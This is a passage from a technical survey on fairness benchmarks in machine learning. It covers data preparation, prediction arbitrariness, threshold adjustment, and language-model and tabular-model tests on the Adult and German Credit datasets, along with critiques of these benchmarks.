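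The German Credit results are harder to use because Friedler and colleagues treated sex as the protected attribute, in the mistaken belief that the file revealed it. The results show how much the methods vary, but not how they treat women. On any dataset, the average over ten splits is also less certain than it looks, because all ten test sets come from the same table, and any two random test sets that each contain a third of the rows share about a third of their people.

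### One dataset prepared in seven ways

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers published up to 2021. Of the 262 experiments that made predictions, half didn't fully explain which columns the model used. A knowledgeable reader could guess the columns in 34 of these, but not in the other 98. Code that reproduced the experiment was available for 39% of the 280 uses.

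Simson and colleagues' main example of how data preparation can affect results is Bank Marketing, a Portuguese bank's records of phone calls selling deposits. Nine papers had prepared this dataset in seven ways. They used two versions of the file, treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and divided age in three ways. Simson and colleagues trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven prepared datasets, ranked the models on each, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

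The average correlation was 0.75 when they ranked the models by F1 score, which rewards finding positive cases without raising false alarms, but only 0.04 when they ranked them by the size of their equalized odds violations. The second-fairest model in one version was the second-least fair in another. Fairness rankings were also unstable when they repeated the experiment with the fairness methods from Friedler and colleagues' study.

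The low correlation of 0.04 is partly expected because the seven versions partly measure different things. A model that treats age groups alike will not necessarily treat married and single people alike. Chance would also lower the correlation if the models were about equally fair, and the correlation between two sets of random splits of the same version would help show by how much. The result is therefore good evidence that a fairness ranking on "Bank Marketing" means little without details of the version used, but weaker evidence that small choices in data preparation would overturn the ranking.

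Researchers have similar freedom with Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health, though the experiment doesn't cover them. On Adult, the 2013 study used 45,222 rows and Dai and colleagues used 46,443. Friedler and colleagues used only the donors' training set and dropped people with missing values, which left 30,162 rows. Researchers also merge Adult's racial groups differently, and those using Heritage Health choose different targets.

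Measured unfairness can depend heavily on which groups are compared. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared four racial groups on ACSIncome, the newer version of the Adult task. For their most accurate model, the largest gap between any two groups in true-positive or false-positive rate was 38 percentage points. When they kept only white and Black people, the gap was 16 points. This is partly automatic, since adding groups can widen a given model's largest gap but never narrow it. But a reader who saw 16 points in one paper and 38 in another might well attribute the smaller gap to the first paper's method.

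Dropping groups also excludes some people from fairness research. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 papers handled race in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal-risk scores. Only one paper kept all six categories, while 38 discarded people from some groups, usually everyone who was neither Black nor white, and 20 merged groups. These papers therefore give little evidence of how well a method works for Asian or Native American defendants.

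A well-documented choice can still be wrong. Of 22 papers that used German Credit, ten reported taking sex from the column from which it cannot be determined. Simson and colleagues point out that readers could at least spot the mistake because the papers described this step. They also found largely the same practices in a sample of papers from 2023, except that researchers had quickly adopted the newer census tasks.

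### Predictions that change when a model is retrained

Even if two researchers prepare the data identically, their models can make different predictions for the same person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by training 101 models of the same kind, each on a random sample of the training rows drawn with replacement, so a person could appear several times or not at all. They repeated this on ten train-test splits for most datasets, including Adult and German Credit.

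Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If B₁ of the B models predict yes and B₀ predict no, then

$$\text{self-consistency}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they divide evenly. Cooper and colleagues then took the majority vote of the 101 models, but withheld the prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. A prediction therefore required at least 87 models to agree. The table shows how many people received no prediction.

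| Dataset | Logistic regression: women / men | Decision tree: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8% / 4.4% | 18.2% / 37.7% |
| German Credit | 20.8% / 21.2% | 65.2% / 65.2% |

On German Credit, retraining a decision tree could easily reverse the prediction for about two-thirds of the borrowers. Logistic regression predictions on Adult changed much less, as expected with a simple model and 30,162 rows. How arbitrary predictions are therefore depends on both the classifier and the dataset, and testing a fairness method on single decision trees requires many more repetitions than testing it on logistic regression.

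Men in Adult went without a prediction more often than women. This is probably because so few women in the data earned over $50,000 that most models confidently predict that a woman did not earn that amount. Dai and colleagues used a different method and also found that more men than women in Adult were close to the decision boundary.

Withholding uncertain predictions made the rest more accurate. An ordinary random forest on Adult misclassified 17% of people, while the vote misclassified 8% of the people it made predictions for. It would have misclassified nearly 40% of the others. But 28% of the men received no prediction, and a lender or employer would still have to decide about them.

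### Are the benchmarks already close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues also report that most fairness benchmarks are "close-to-fair" once researchers account for this arbitrariness, even before applying a fairness method. On COMPAS and German Credit, for example, the groups' error rates differed by only a few points. Adult was one of two exceptions.

The study's false-positive and false-negative rates need correcting. It defines the false-positive rate in the usual way, as a share of the people whose recorded outcome is negative, but in its tables each group's two rates add up to the group's total error rate. For women on Adult, the random forest has 3.7% false positives, 5.3% false negatives and 9.0% errors. These numbers are consistent only if both rates are shares of all the women.

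The usual rates can be calculated from the tables. A group's base rate equals its share of positive predictions, minus the false positives, plus the false negatives. For women on Adult this is 9.8% − 3.7% + 5.3% = 11.4%, so the false-negative rate is 5.3/11.4, or about 46%. The next table does the same for other cases. The recalculated figures are approximate because they come from the average results of individual models.

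| Data and model | False-positive gap: printed | False-positive gap: recalculated | False-negative gap: printed | False-negative gap: recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 6.0 points | 10 points | 6.3 points | 10 points |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 2.1 points | 8 points | 2.4 points | 16 points |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.7 points | 22 points | 1.6 points | 3 points |
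| German Credit, decision tree | 0.7 points | 3 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |

On Adult, the correction reverses the direction of the false-negative gap. The forest misses about 46% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. The printed figure is higher for men only because there are many more high earners among them.

Voting doesn't remove the gaps either. With a version of the procedure that withholds few predictions, the recalculated gaps on COMPAS are still about 7 and 18 points. So the claim that most benchmarks are nearly fair looks wrong for COMPAS, at least if fairness means equalized odds. The evidence that retraining changes many individual predictions still stands, because it doesn't depend on these rates.

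The German Credit results can't show whether the models treat men and women equally. Cooper and colleagues used the corrected file and removed the 310 borrowers whose code covers both men and women. That was careful, but it left 92 women, all single, to compare with 598 men who were or had been married. A test set would contain between 18 and 28 women, only a handful with bad loans. The 22-point gap may therefore be mostly noise, and the tiny gaps in the printed table are not good evidence of equal treatment.

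Voting also did little to reduce the demographic parity gap, the measure that the 2013 study used. With random forests on Adult, the gap fell from 20 points to 19 in the version that withholds few predictions. Unequal base rates cause most of this gap, and averaging models doesn't change those rates.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

A researcher who picks the most accurate model may be choosing among a huge number of near-ties. Dai and colleagues studied these near-ties on Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health. They first estimated each person's probability p of a positive outcome, then worked out how much expected accuracy a model would lose by giving some people the opposite prediction. Changing one person's prediction adds

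$$|2p-1|$$

expected errors. For someone with a 55% chance of repaying a loan, that is only 0.1. For someone with a 95% chance, it is 0.9. The cheapest way to close a demographic parity gap is therefore to change the predictions about which the model is least certain, and Dai and colleagues show how to find the best set of changes quickly.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost by closing the parity gap | Predictions that differ in a typical model within 2 points of the best |
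|---|---|---|
| German Credit | under 0.5 points | 12% |
| Adult | just over 2 points | 7% |
| Heritage Health | under 0.5 points | 5% |

The last column compares the best model with one chosen at random from all those whose expected accuracy is at most two points lower. On German Credit, their predictions differ for roughly one borrower in eight. The predictions of two models chosen at random from this group would typically differ for even more borrowers.

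The middle column probably understates how much accuracy is lost by making a model fair. Dai and colleagues count any list of yes-or-no answers as a model, including lists that no ordinary training procedure would produce. A method that has to learn a rule for new people would probably lose more accuracy. Dai and colleagues also measure accuracy against their own estimates of p, so errors in those estimates could hide some of the loss, although they got similar results when they replaced logistic regression with boosted trees.

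On German Credit, closing the gap changed the predictions of 11.6% of the borrowers labeled women and 3.3% of those labeled men. Among randomly chosen models of similar accuracy, the figures were 6.2% and 5.1%. The sex labels are unreliable because Dai and colleagues kept all 1,000 borrowers, but the same effect applies to other groups of unequal size. Changing one prediction in a group of 310 moves its average more than twice as far as in a group of 690, so a method that closes the gap with few changes mostly changes predictions in the smaller group.

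Dai and colleagues worry that this exposes a disadvantaged group to more arbitrary decisions. But in the group with fewer positive predictions, their procedure only changes negative predictions to positive ones. If a positive prediction means a loan, the applicants with the most reason to complain are those in the other group whose approvals became refusals.

### Giving every method the same chance

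In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) suggest another cause for much of the instability in earlier comparisons. They attribute it to a lack of tuning, meaning that researchers hadn't searched for good values of the settings that a method needs before training. They also found that data cleaning can change how well a fairness method works. If they are right about tuning, some of the apparent weakness of fairness methods came from the way researchers ran them.

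*Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) criticizes an earlier study for comparing methods at single points instead of along their accuracy-fairness curves. In such a comparison, one method may look more accurate than another only because its setting enforces less fairness.

Cruz and Hardt tried to remove both kinds of advantage. They compared elaborate fairness methods with threshold adjustment, a method Hardt and two co-authors proposed in 2016 that sets a separate cut-off for each group. Many later papers reported improving on it, but Cruz and Hardt identify two reasons why those improvements may not have been real.

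One problem with comparisons of fairness methods is that the methods often started from different models. Suppose a new fairness method built on boosted trees is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap in error rates, while threshold adjustment applied to a logistic regression is 78% accurate with the same gap. The two-point difference may arise because the boosted trees rank people better than the logistic regression does. To check, Cruz and Hardt take the fair model's scores and choose the cut-offs that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness, a step they call "unprocessing". They can then apply threshold adjustment to the same scores and see whether the new method still has an advantage.

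The other reason is that researchers usually required threshold adjustment to remove the gap completely but let other methods leave a gap of a few points. Removing the gap completely lowers accuracy more, and can require making some people's decisions at random. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version that allows a gap of any chosen size, so they could compare all the methods at the same level of fairness.

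They trained 1,000 models on each of the five newer census tasks, using 20 combinations of classifiers and fairness methods with 50 random settings each. Additional tests, including some on a survey of medical spending, brought the total to 11,000 models. In every test, the most accurate model, once its cut-offs were adjusted, matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. This supports the conjecture that Ding and colleagues made about the census tasks two years earlier.

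On three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing these methods use may be one reason. One method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

The 2013 recoding did badly in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, reaching small gaps in equalized odds only with a large loss of accuracy. But it was designed for demographic parity, and when base rates differ, a method that achieves demographic parity will usually violate equalized odds. Comparing methods at equal levels of demographic parity would be fairer to it.

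None of these results come from the three older datasets. Cruz and Hardt rejected German Credit because of its size, its age and the unusable sex column, and they used ACSIncome in place of Adult. Their finding probably applies to Adult, whose columns and target are similar to those of ACSIncome. It is less certain to apply to German Credit, where 1,000 rows may be too few to produce scores close to the best possible.

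Threshold adjustment also requires the decision-maker to know each person's group and to treat the groups differently. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far American law permits this. A company that cannot use the protected attribute when making decisions may still need a more elaborate method, even if threshold adjustment performs better on a benchmark.

Unequal effort is still hard to rule out in newer papers. Ravishankar and colleagues, whose 2025 method uses all three datasets, prove that their neural network reaches the intended solution, but only for a simplified case with suitable starting values. For the general case, they write that several random starts can achieve it in practice. Using several starts is normal, but if a researcher keeps the best of them for a new method and runs the comparison method only once, part of the difference in results is luck.

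### Shared software and standard splits

Researchers have built shared test software to address these problems. Friedler and colleagues published theirs so that others could add methods and datasets. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that change how a model trains, also attributes unfair comparisons to inconsistent preparation and splits. It proposes one standard procedure for scaling columns, removing outliers and splitting rows.

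A standard procedure makes results from different papers comparable, which would already be an improvement for Adult. But it can't show whether the ranking of methods would change under another reasonable choice, and researchers may gradually fit their methods to the standard version. Removing outliers also needs care in fairness research, because a small group may account for a disproportionate share of the unusual rows.

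Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results for more than one way of preparing the data, but this multiplies the number of models to train. Three ways of grouping race on Adult, three income cut-offs from the reconstructed data and ten random splits require 90 runs for each setting of each method. With 50 settings, that is 4,500 models per method, which is easy for logistic regression but takes a lot of computing for a large neural network.

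## Language models tested on Adult and German Credit

The methods described so far learn from the dataset how people's characteristics relate to their outcomes. A language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text, so it can guess a person's income without labeled examples from Adult. Since 2023, researchers have used Adult and German Credit to test whether such guesses are accurate and fair. However, both datasets are on the internet, so a model's training text may include the correct answers.

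### Turning a row into a prompt

A short program turns each row into text and adds a question about the target. An invented row of Adult might become:

> This person took part in a US survey in 1994. Age: 41. Employer: private company. Education: bachelor's degree. Marital status: married. Occupation: sales. Sex: female. Hours worked per week: 45. Did this person earn more than $50,000 a year? Answer yes or no.

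The program records the language model's answer as 1 or 0, and the researcher calculates accuracy and the parity gap as for any classifier. Researchers call the prompt zero-shot if its only row is the one to be classified, and few-shot if it also contains other people's rows with their recorded outcomes.

Studies word the rows differently, and *Accept or Deny?* (2025) compares several ways of writing them out as text for loan decisions. Wording matters because the labels are part of a language model's input, while an ordinary classifier ignores them. The wrong labels in the old German Credit documentation therefore do more harm with language models. Rows written with those labels would describe nearly all the borrowers as foreign workers and many of the bank's best customers as having no checking account.

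### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Adult

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used test sets of 200 people from Adult. In one set, men and women had equal base rates, so a perfect classifier would have had no parity gap. With zero-shot prompts, GPT-3.5 had a gap of 17 percentage points and GPT-4 a gap of 21. If half of the 200 were women, the standard error of each gap is about 7 points. The gaps are therefore fairly good evidence that both models favored men, but they don't show which model favored them more.

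In another test set, every man was a high earner and no woman was, a base-rate difference of 100 points. GPT-4's gap of 71 points between the shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners was smaller than the 100 points a perfect classifier would have had. The reported equalized odds difference of 0.95 is even less informative, because a test set without high-earning women has no true-positive rate for women. The figures fit a calculation that counted the missing rate as zero. If GPT-4 predicted a high income for 95 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, its gap would be 71 points and its accuracy would be the reported 85.5%.

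*DecodingTrust* also concludes that 16 solved examples with equal base rates are enough to make the models noticeably fairer. On the test set with a 50-point difference in base rates, these examples reduced GPT-3.5's gap by only about six points, from 31 to 25. The larger apparent drop, from 46 points to 25, compares different test sets, since the 46 comes from the one with the 100-point difference. The test set with equal base rates supports the conclusion better, because 32 balanced examples reduced the gap there from 17 points to 3 for GPT-3.5 and from 21 to 10 for GPT-4. When all the high earners in the examples were men, GPT-4's gap was 28 points.

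Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on ten of Adult's columns in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, keeping the dataset's ordinary mix of people. The table shows how GPT-3.5's results differed between men and women.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Parity gap | Difference in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.9 points | 48.3 points |
| Zero-shot, without the sex column | 28.7 points | 27.3 points |
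| 50 solved examples | 25.7 points | 27.1 points |
| 50 examples with the outcomes reversed | 14.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Further training on Adult | 19.0 points | about 7 points |

The zero-shot gap is twice the 19.45-point difference in the recorded outcomes, so unequal base rates can't explain all of it. Removing the sex column also narrowed the gap much more than it did with Kamiran and Calders's decision tree. This suggests that GPT-3.5 responded to the word "female" itself and not only to proxies such as marital status. Further training on Adult brought the gap close to the recorded difference, as one would expect if the model had learned the pattern in the data.

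Reversing the outcomes in the examples is an easy remedy to try, but it reduced accuracy to 68% for women and 61% for men. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate for both groups.

### A constant prediction on German Credit

On German Credit, GPT-3.5's zero-shot parity gap was only 0.4 points, because the model classified about 98% of both women and men as good borrowers. Liu and colleagues recognized that this wasn't a sign of fairness and suggested that the column descriptions were too vague for the model.

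The model's accuracy on German Credit was 47% for women and 56% for men, oddly low given that labeling every borrower good should be right about 70% of the time. The published rates imply that only about 45% of the women and 57% of the men in the test set were good borrowers. The test set may have left out people with no entry for their checking account, a group that includes many of the bank's best customers. The comparison by sex is unreliable anyway, because a borrower's sex can't be recovered from the column it uses.

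### What memorized rows do to the scores

If a model has memorized a row, it can repeat the recorded outcome without predicting anything. Suppose it has memorized a share m of the test rows, equally often in both groups, and has a parity gap of g on the others. Its answers for the memorized rows have the same gap as the recorded outcomes, so

$$\text{measured gap}=m\,(b_A-b_B)+(1-m)\,g$$

Here b is a group's base rate, and g is negative if the model favors group B. For example, a model might be 79% accurate on new people, with a parity gap of 40 points and a 48-point difference in true-positive rates. If it has memorized half of a test set whose base rates differ by 20 points, its measured accuracy rises to 89.5% and its parity gap falls to 30 points. The difference in true-positive rates falls to 24 points, because the model classifies every memorized high earner correctly in both groups.

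Memorization can also make a model look less fair. A model with no parity gap on new people would have a measured gap of 10 points on the same test set. A model that has memorized both groups equally well always looks better on equalized odds, but one that has memorized more men than women could look biased for that reason alone.

### Testing for memorization

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) developed four tests. In the first, they gave a model the initial rows of a file and asked for the next ones. In the second, they gave it several rows from the middle and asked for the row that followed. In the third, they asked for one unusual value missing from a row, and in the fourth, for only the beginning of the next row.

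GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the opening rows of Adult word for word. But neither completed any of 250 rows from random places in the file, or filled in any of 250 missing values of fnlwgt, the survey weight. The opening rows appear in many online tutorials, which probably explains the difference. GPT-4 correctly guessed the beginning of the next row 27% of the time, about as often as a simple statistical guess (26%). It had memorized some smaller tables much more fully, completing 125 of 136 rows of Iris, a table of flower measurements.

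These results make it unlikely that either model had memorized most of Adult, but they don't rule it out, since a model may have stored rows that a prompt doesn't bring out. Both models had also learned Adult's column names, typical values and correlations. A model could have learned from tutorials that husbands with degrees often earn over $50,000 in this table, which would help it on the test even if it had memorized no rows.

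German Credit wasn't among the 11 tables in the study. With only 1,000 rows, it may be easier to memorize than Adult. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) lists both among the tables that models are likely to have seen, and criticizes five papers for not checking for this. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that the earlier tests miss contamination in smaller and open models. Its tests instead have models complete or recognize rows, using altered copies of the data, and compare their answers with those of simple non-neural programs.

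None of the studies discussed here tests a language model on Heritage Health or checks whether one has memorized it. Memorization may be less likely because entrants had to accept the contest's terms before downloading the files. Bordt and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had memorized a credit dataset that also required registration. But copies of the Heritage files circulate, so memorization can't be ruled out without a test.

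### Altered copies and unseen data

Bordt and colleagues also measured how much memorization helps. They gave the models each table in four versions: the original, one with slightly changed numbers, one with reworded columns and rounded values, and one with anonymous columns of standardized numbers. These changes barely affect an ordinary classifier, but they make the rows harder for a language model to recognize. For comparison, they built a version of ACSIncome, the newer census task, from the 2022 survey and found no evidence that the models had memorized it.

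| Form of the data | Adult: GPT-3.5 | Adult: GPT-4 | 2022 census: GPT-3.5 | 2022 census: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 81% | 78% | 78% |
| Numbers slightly changed | 78% | 81% | 77% | 78% |
| Columns reworded | 75% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Columns anonymous | 70% | 63% | 59% | 57% |

Each prompt included 20 solved examples. Accuracy on the memorized tables fell by six points on average between the first and third forms, but by only two or three on Adult. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point, so the evidence that memorization inflated the Adult scores is weak. The evidence is much stronger for a table of Titanic passengers, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 96% to 80%.

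The larger drop in the last row shows that the models relied on what the columns meant. They could apply general knowledge about education, work and pay to people they had never seen, but were poor at finding patterns in unlabeled numbers. A fairness test on unseen data therefore largely measures the associations a language model has already learned about men and women, whereas a classifier trained on Adult would reproduce the differences between men and women in that dataset.

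### Scores instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no answer hides how sure the model is. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, offered models two lettered answers and read off the probability that they gave to each letter:

$$\text{score}=\frac{P(\text{above \$50,000})}{P(\text{above \$50,000})+P(\text{below \$50,000})}$$

One study tested 17 language models on data from 160,000 people in ACSIncome, without showing the models any solved examples. Because models can favor whichever answer comes first, it presented the answers in both orders and averaged the scores. It used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the scores ranked people.

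| Model | Ranking score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned to follow instructions | 0.86 | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned to follow instructions | 0.86 | 69% |
| Gemma 7B, tuned to follow instructions | 0.84 | 37% |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 0.90 | 82% |
| Majority-class baseline | 0.50 | 63% |

Gemma ranked people well but predicted a high income for almost everyone. Like the fair forest, it would therefore have almost no parity gap at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

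The form of the question also changed the scores. GPT-4o mini's scores differed from the true shares of high earners by 0.24 on average with lettered answers, but by 0.05 when Cruz and colleagues asked it to state a probability. With lettered answers, the two worst models gave Black people scores 0.17 and 0.13 lower, on average, than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. The other models had no differences this large, and some reversed the pattern. A fairness result for one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

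### Newer language models

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), GPT-4o mini reached 87.1% accuracy on Adult with a parity gap of 16.1 points between the sexes. Combining it with the fairness method LTDD reduced the gap to 1.7 points, but accuracy fell to 78.7%, only a few points above the majority-class baseline. GPT-4o mini's result without LTDD is far better than GPT-3.5's in 2023, though differences in setup could explain some of the improvement. It also matches the accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers on Adult, so it would be worth repeating on unseen data.

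*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) tests models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on German Credit, alone and in groups, using prompts with ten solved examples. Newer models don't fix the dataset's problems, such as its small number of young borrowers. Companies have also released much stronger models since, so none of these figures shows how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

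### Models built for tables

Other models process the table as numbers. One of them, TabPFN, is a neural network that uses labeled rows to predict outcomes for new people without further training. Its standard version was trained only on millions of artificial tables, so it can't have memorized Adult. TabDPT, a similar model, was trained on real tables, so a researcher would have to check whether they included Adult.

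Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN with older language models on Adult:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 85.7% | 17.0 points |
| TabPFN with selected examples | 82.1% | 5.5 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.0% | 14.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 with a fairness method | 77.9% | 6.6 points |

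The selected examples were people whose protected attribute was hard to guess from their other columns. Selecting them worked better than randomly replacing TabPFN's predictions with "no", which would give about 79% accuracy at the same gap. The GPT-3.5 method was slightly less accurate than random replacement would be at that method's gap.

An older remedy, which adjusts every column to remove its linear relationship with the protected attribute, backfired. On German Credit, TabPFN correctly predicted the protected attribute 72.5% of the time from the original columns and 100% of the time from the adjusted ones. The adjustment depends on a person's group, which leaves a trace that a powerful model can detect. The same happened on the study's other seven datasets, and on ACSIncome the parity gap rose from 0.14 to 0.26. Adjusting only the labeled examples, and not the data for new people,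 avoided the problem.

TabPFN is also vulnerable to biased samples. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) removed 70% of the women with long working hours from the Adult training data to imitate a survey that such women are reluctant to answer. TabPFN's average parity gap for race and sex rose from 16 points to 23, while a random forest's rose from 12 to 16 with the same accuracy.

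Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, tested newer versions on 120 census tasks. TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2 were the most accurate models on average but also among the least fair. Their own model, FairTFM, includes fairness in the original training on artificial tables. For each table, a program picks a random column as the protected attribute, and the shared part of the network learns to minimize

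$$L_{\text{outcome}}-\lambda L_{\text{protected}}$$

The first term is the error in predicting the outcome, and the second is the error in guessing the protected attribute. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding that attribute. A user only has to mark the protected column in the labeled examples and doesn't need to know its values for new people.

FairTFM improved the fairness measures by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary model of this kind, but lowered accuracy by 2% to 11%. That loss could be serious on some of the tasks, such as ACSMobility, where Ding and colleagues' boosted tree beat the majority-class baseline by only about two points.

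## Arguments for and against judging fairness methods on these datasets

Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM mainly on the newer census tasks, but added Adult, German Credit and COMPAS to check that the results didn't depend on one source of data. Critics doubt that tests on such datasets reveal much about fairness, and they have four main objections.

Much of the criticism comes from researchers in the field. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of courts, employers and other institutions, so nobody can establish it by examining software alone. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue against using COMPAS as a general-purpose benchmark. Suresh Venkatasubramanian co-wrote both papers and the 2018 comparison of fairness methods on Adult and German Credit. Bao and colleagues write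 about criminal justice, but several of their arguments also apply to survey, loan and insurance-claim data.

### Predictions that lead to no decision

A gap between groups in positive predictions matters if those predictions help or harm people, for example by getting them a loan or raising their premium. But nobody in these datasets gains or loses anything from a researcher's predictions, so closing the gap benefits no one, and a small gap isn't evidence of fair treatment.

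The objection is strongest for Adult, where it is hard to name anyone who would use the prediction. It is weaker for German Credit and Heritage Health, because a bank or a health network could act on the predictions, though the datasets don't record the results of doing so.

Researchers sometimes misdescribe the outcomes recorded in these datasets as decisions. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* lists income prediction among "fairness-critical decision domains". *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) calls German Credit's bad outcomes "credit denial" and reports higher denial rates among younger applicants, although the bank lent to everyone in the dataset. One of the researchers behind *It's COMPASlicated* had repeatedly reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable one for a defendant because the dataset codes it as 1.

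Real decisions may not follow a classifier's predictions. Suppose a classifier recommends loans for 70 of 100 younger applicants and 70 of 100 older ones, so it has no demographic parity gap. If a loan officer rejects a fifth of the younger applicants the classifier recommends but none of the older ones, 56 younger and 70 older people get loans, a gap of 14 percentage points. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to consider the whole system the "framing trap". Bao and colleagues cite studies in which many judges ignored the recommendations of risk assessment tools. Some studies suggest that judges overrode recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, though it isn't clear how this affects disparities in detention.

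A defender of the benchmarks can reply that they test the algorithm rather than the people who make lending decisions. A method that equalizes the share of 1s across groups does the same arithmetic whether a 1 means a loan or a high income. Selbst and colleagues themselves call most individual contributions to the field "excellent on their own terms".

This reply works for demographic parity and equalized odds, because swapping the 1s and 0s doesn't change whether a classifier satisfies them, but it doesn't work for equal opportunity. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 80% in both groups and false-positive rates of 30% and 10% satisfies equal opportunity. Reversing the coding would make its true-positive rates 70% and 90%, so it would no longer satisfy the measure. Researchers therefore need to know which outcome is good for people before choosing equal opportunity, and on Adult that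 depends on whether a lender or a tax office would use the prediction.

### Records that differ from the world

Another objection is that fairness measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which may poorly reflect what matters. If they reflect it less well for one group than for another, a classifier can appear fair on the data but still be unfair.

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) formalize this argument. They distinguish the "construct space", which contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from the "observed space", which contains the available measurements. For example, a college may want students with grit but have only their answers to a survey about it. Because nobody can see the construct space directly, anyone who claims that a decision is fair has to assume something about that space.

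"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" describes two common assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements are close to the truth. "We're all equal" means that the groups are essentially alike in the qualities that matter, so any large difference in the data comes from how people were measured. The paper proves that, under the second assumption, giving groups similar decisions guarantees a process that doesn't discriminate between them. If that assumption is false, the same policy can disadvantage the better-qualified group.

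Demographic parity therefore depends on an assumption that the dataset can't confirm. Equalized odds relies on the recorded outcomes being right, as the example of the harshly marked students showed.

An example based on a case in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) shows how much this can matter. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 300 of whom commit another crime. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% of those in group B, and nobody else. The data record only arrests. Model P predicts these arrests perfectly. Model Q flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, whether or not the police caught them, and nobody else.

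| Model | True-positive rate in the records, A / B | False-positive rate in the records, A / B | Share of all reoffenders flagged, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 80% / 50% |
| Q | 60% / 60% | 4.7% / 10.6% | 60% / 60% |

P satisfies equalized odds on the records and Q doesn't, but in reality Q treats reoffenders in both groups alike and P has a gap of 30 points. Fabris and colleagues make the same point about COMPAS, where the target is also arrest, writing that methods with equal true-positive rates on such data are fair only in the observed space.

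The three datasets differ in how closely their targets match what they are meant to measure. German Credit's target, whether someone repaid a loan, is close to what a lender wants to know. Heritage Health's target, days in hospital, is a less certain measure of the need for care, as research by Obermeyer and colleagues on medical costs suggests. For Adult, it is hard even to say what the target is meant to measure. The survey answers are roughly right as a record of what people earned, but if income is supposed to represent ability or effort, the gap between men and women may partly reflect discrimination by employers.

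A researcher can also defend parity by accepting "we're all equal" as a policy instead of a belief, which Friedler and colleagues allow. On this view, the groups may really differ, but for reasons outside people's control, and the decision should ignore those differences. A researcher can reasonably take this position, but should state it, since it determines whether a smaller gap counts as an improvement.

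Defenders can also point out that newer data has the same problem, since a bank's current records contain measurements that may differ from the truth. Errors in the target don't matter when a researcher only wants to know whether an algorithm equalizes error rates against a given column. But the example above shows that such errors can reverse a comparison between two methods, so this argument is stronger for testing one algorithm than for ranking several.

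### Whose disadvantage the columns record

Researchers can measure a gap only between groups that a dataset identifies. None of the three datasets has a column for religion, disability or sexual orientation. If researchers keep using these datasets, they will learn a lot about the few kinds of disadvantage that the data cover and little about the others, however serious the harm.

Software narrows the choice further. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses only two groups per protected attribute, partly because all the fairness methods in the AIF360 toolkit support that format. Convenience can even outweigh accuracy. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) uses sex as the protected attribute on German Credit, seven years after Grömping showed that the column used for it doesn't record sex. Selbst and colleagues worry that researchers may become "accidental kingmakers" by favoring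 the concerns of groups that already have access to researchers.

One argument for using these datasets is that the algorithms work the same way whatever a column represents. Raff and colleagues showed how to test this by protecting each column in turn, and a method that works for sex could in principle work for disability. Some columns are also missing for good reason, because Heritage Provider Network withheld data that might have identified patients.

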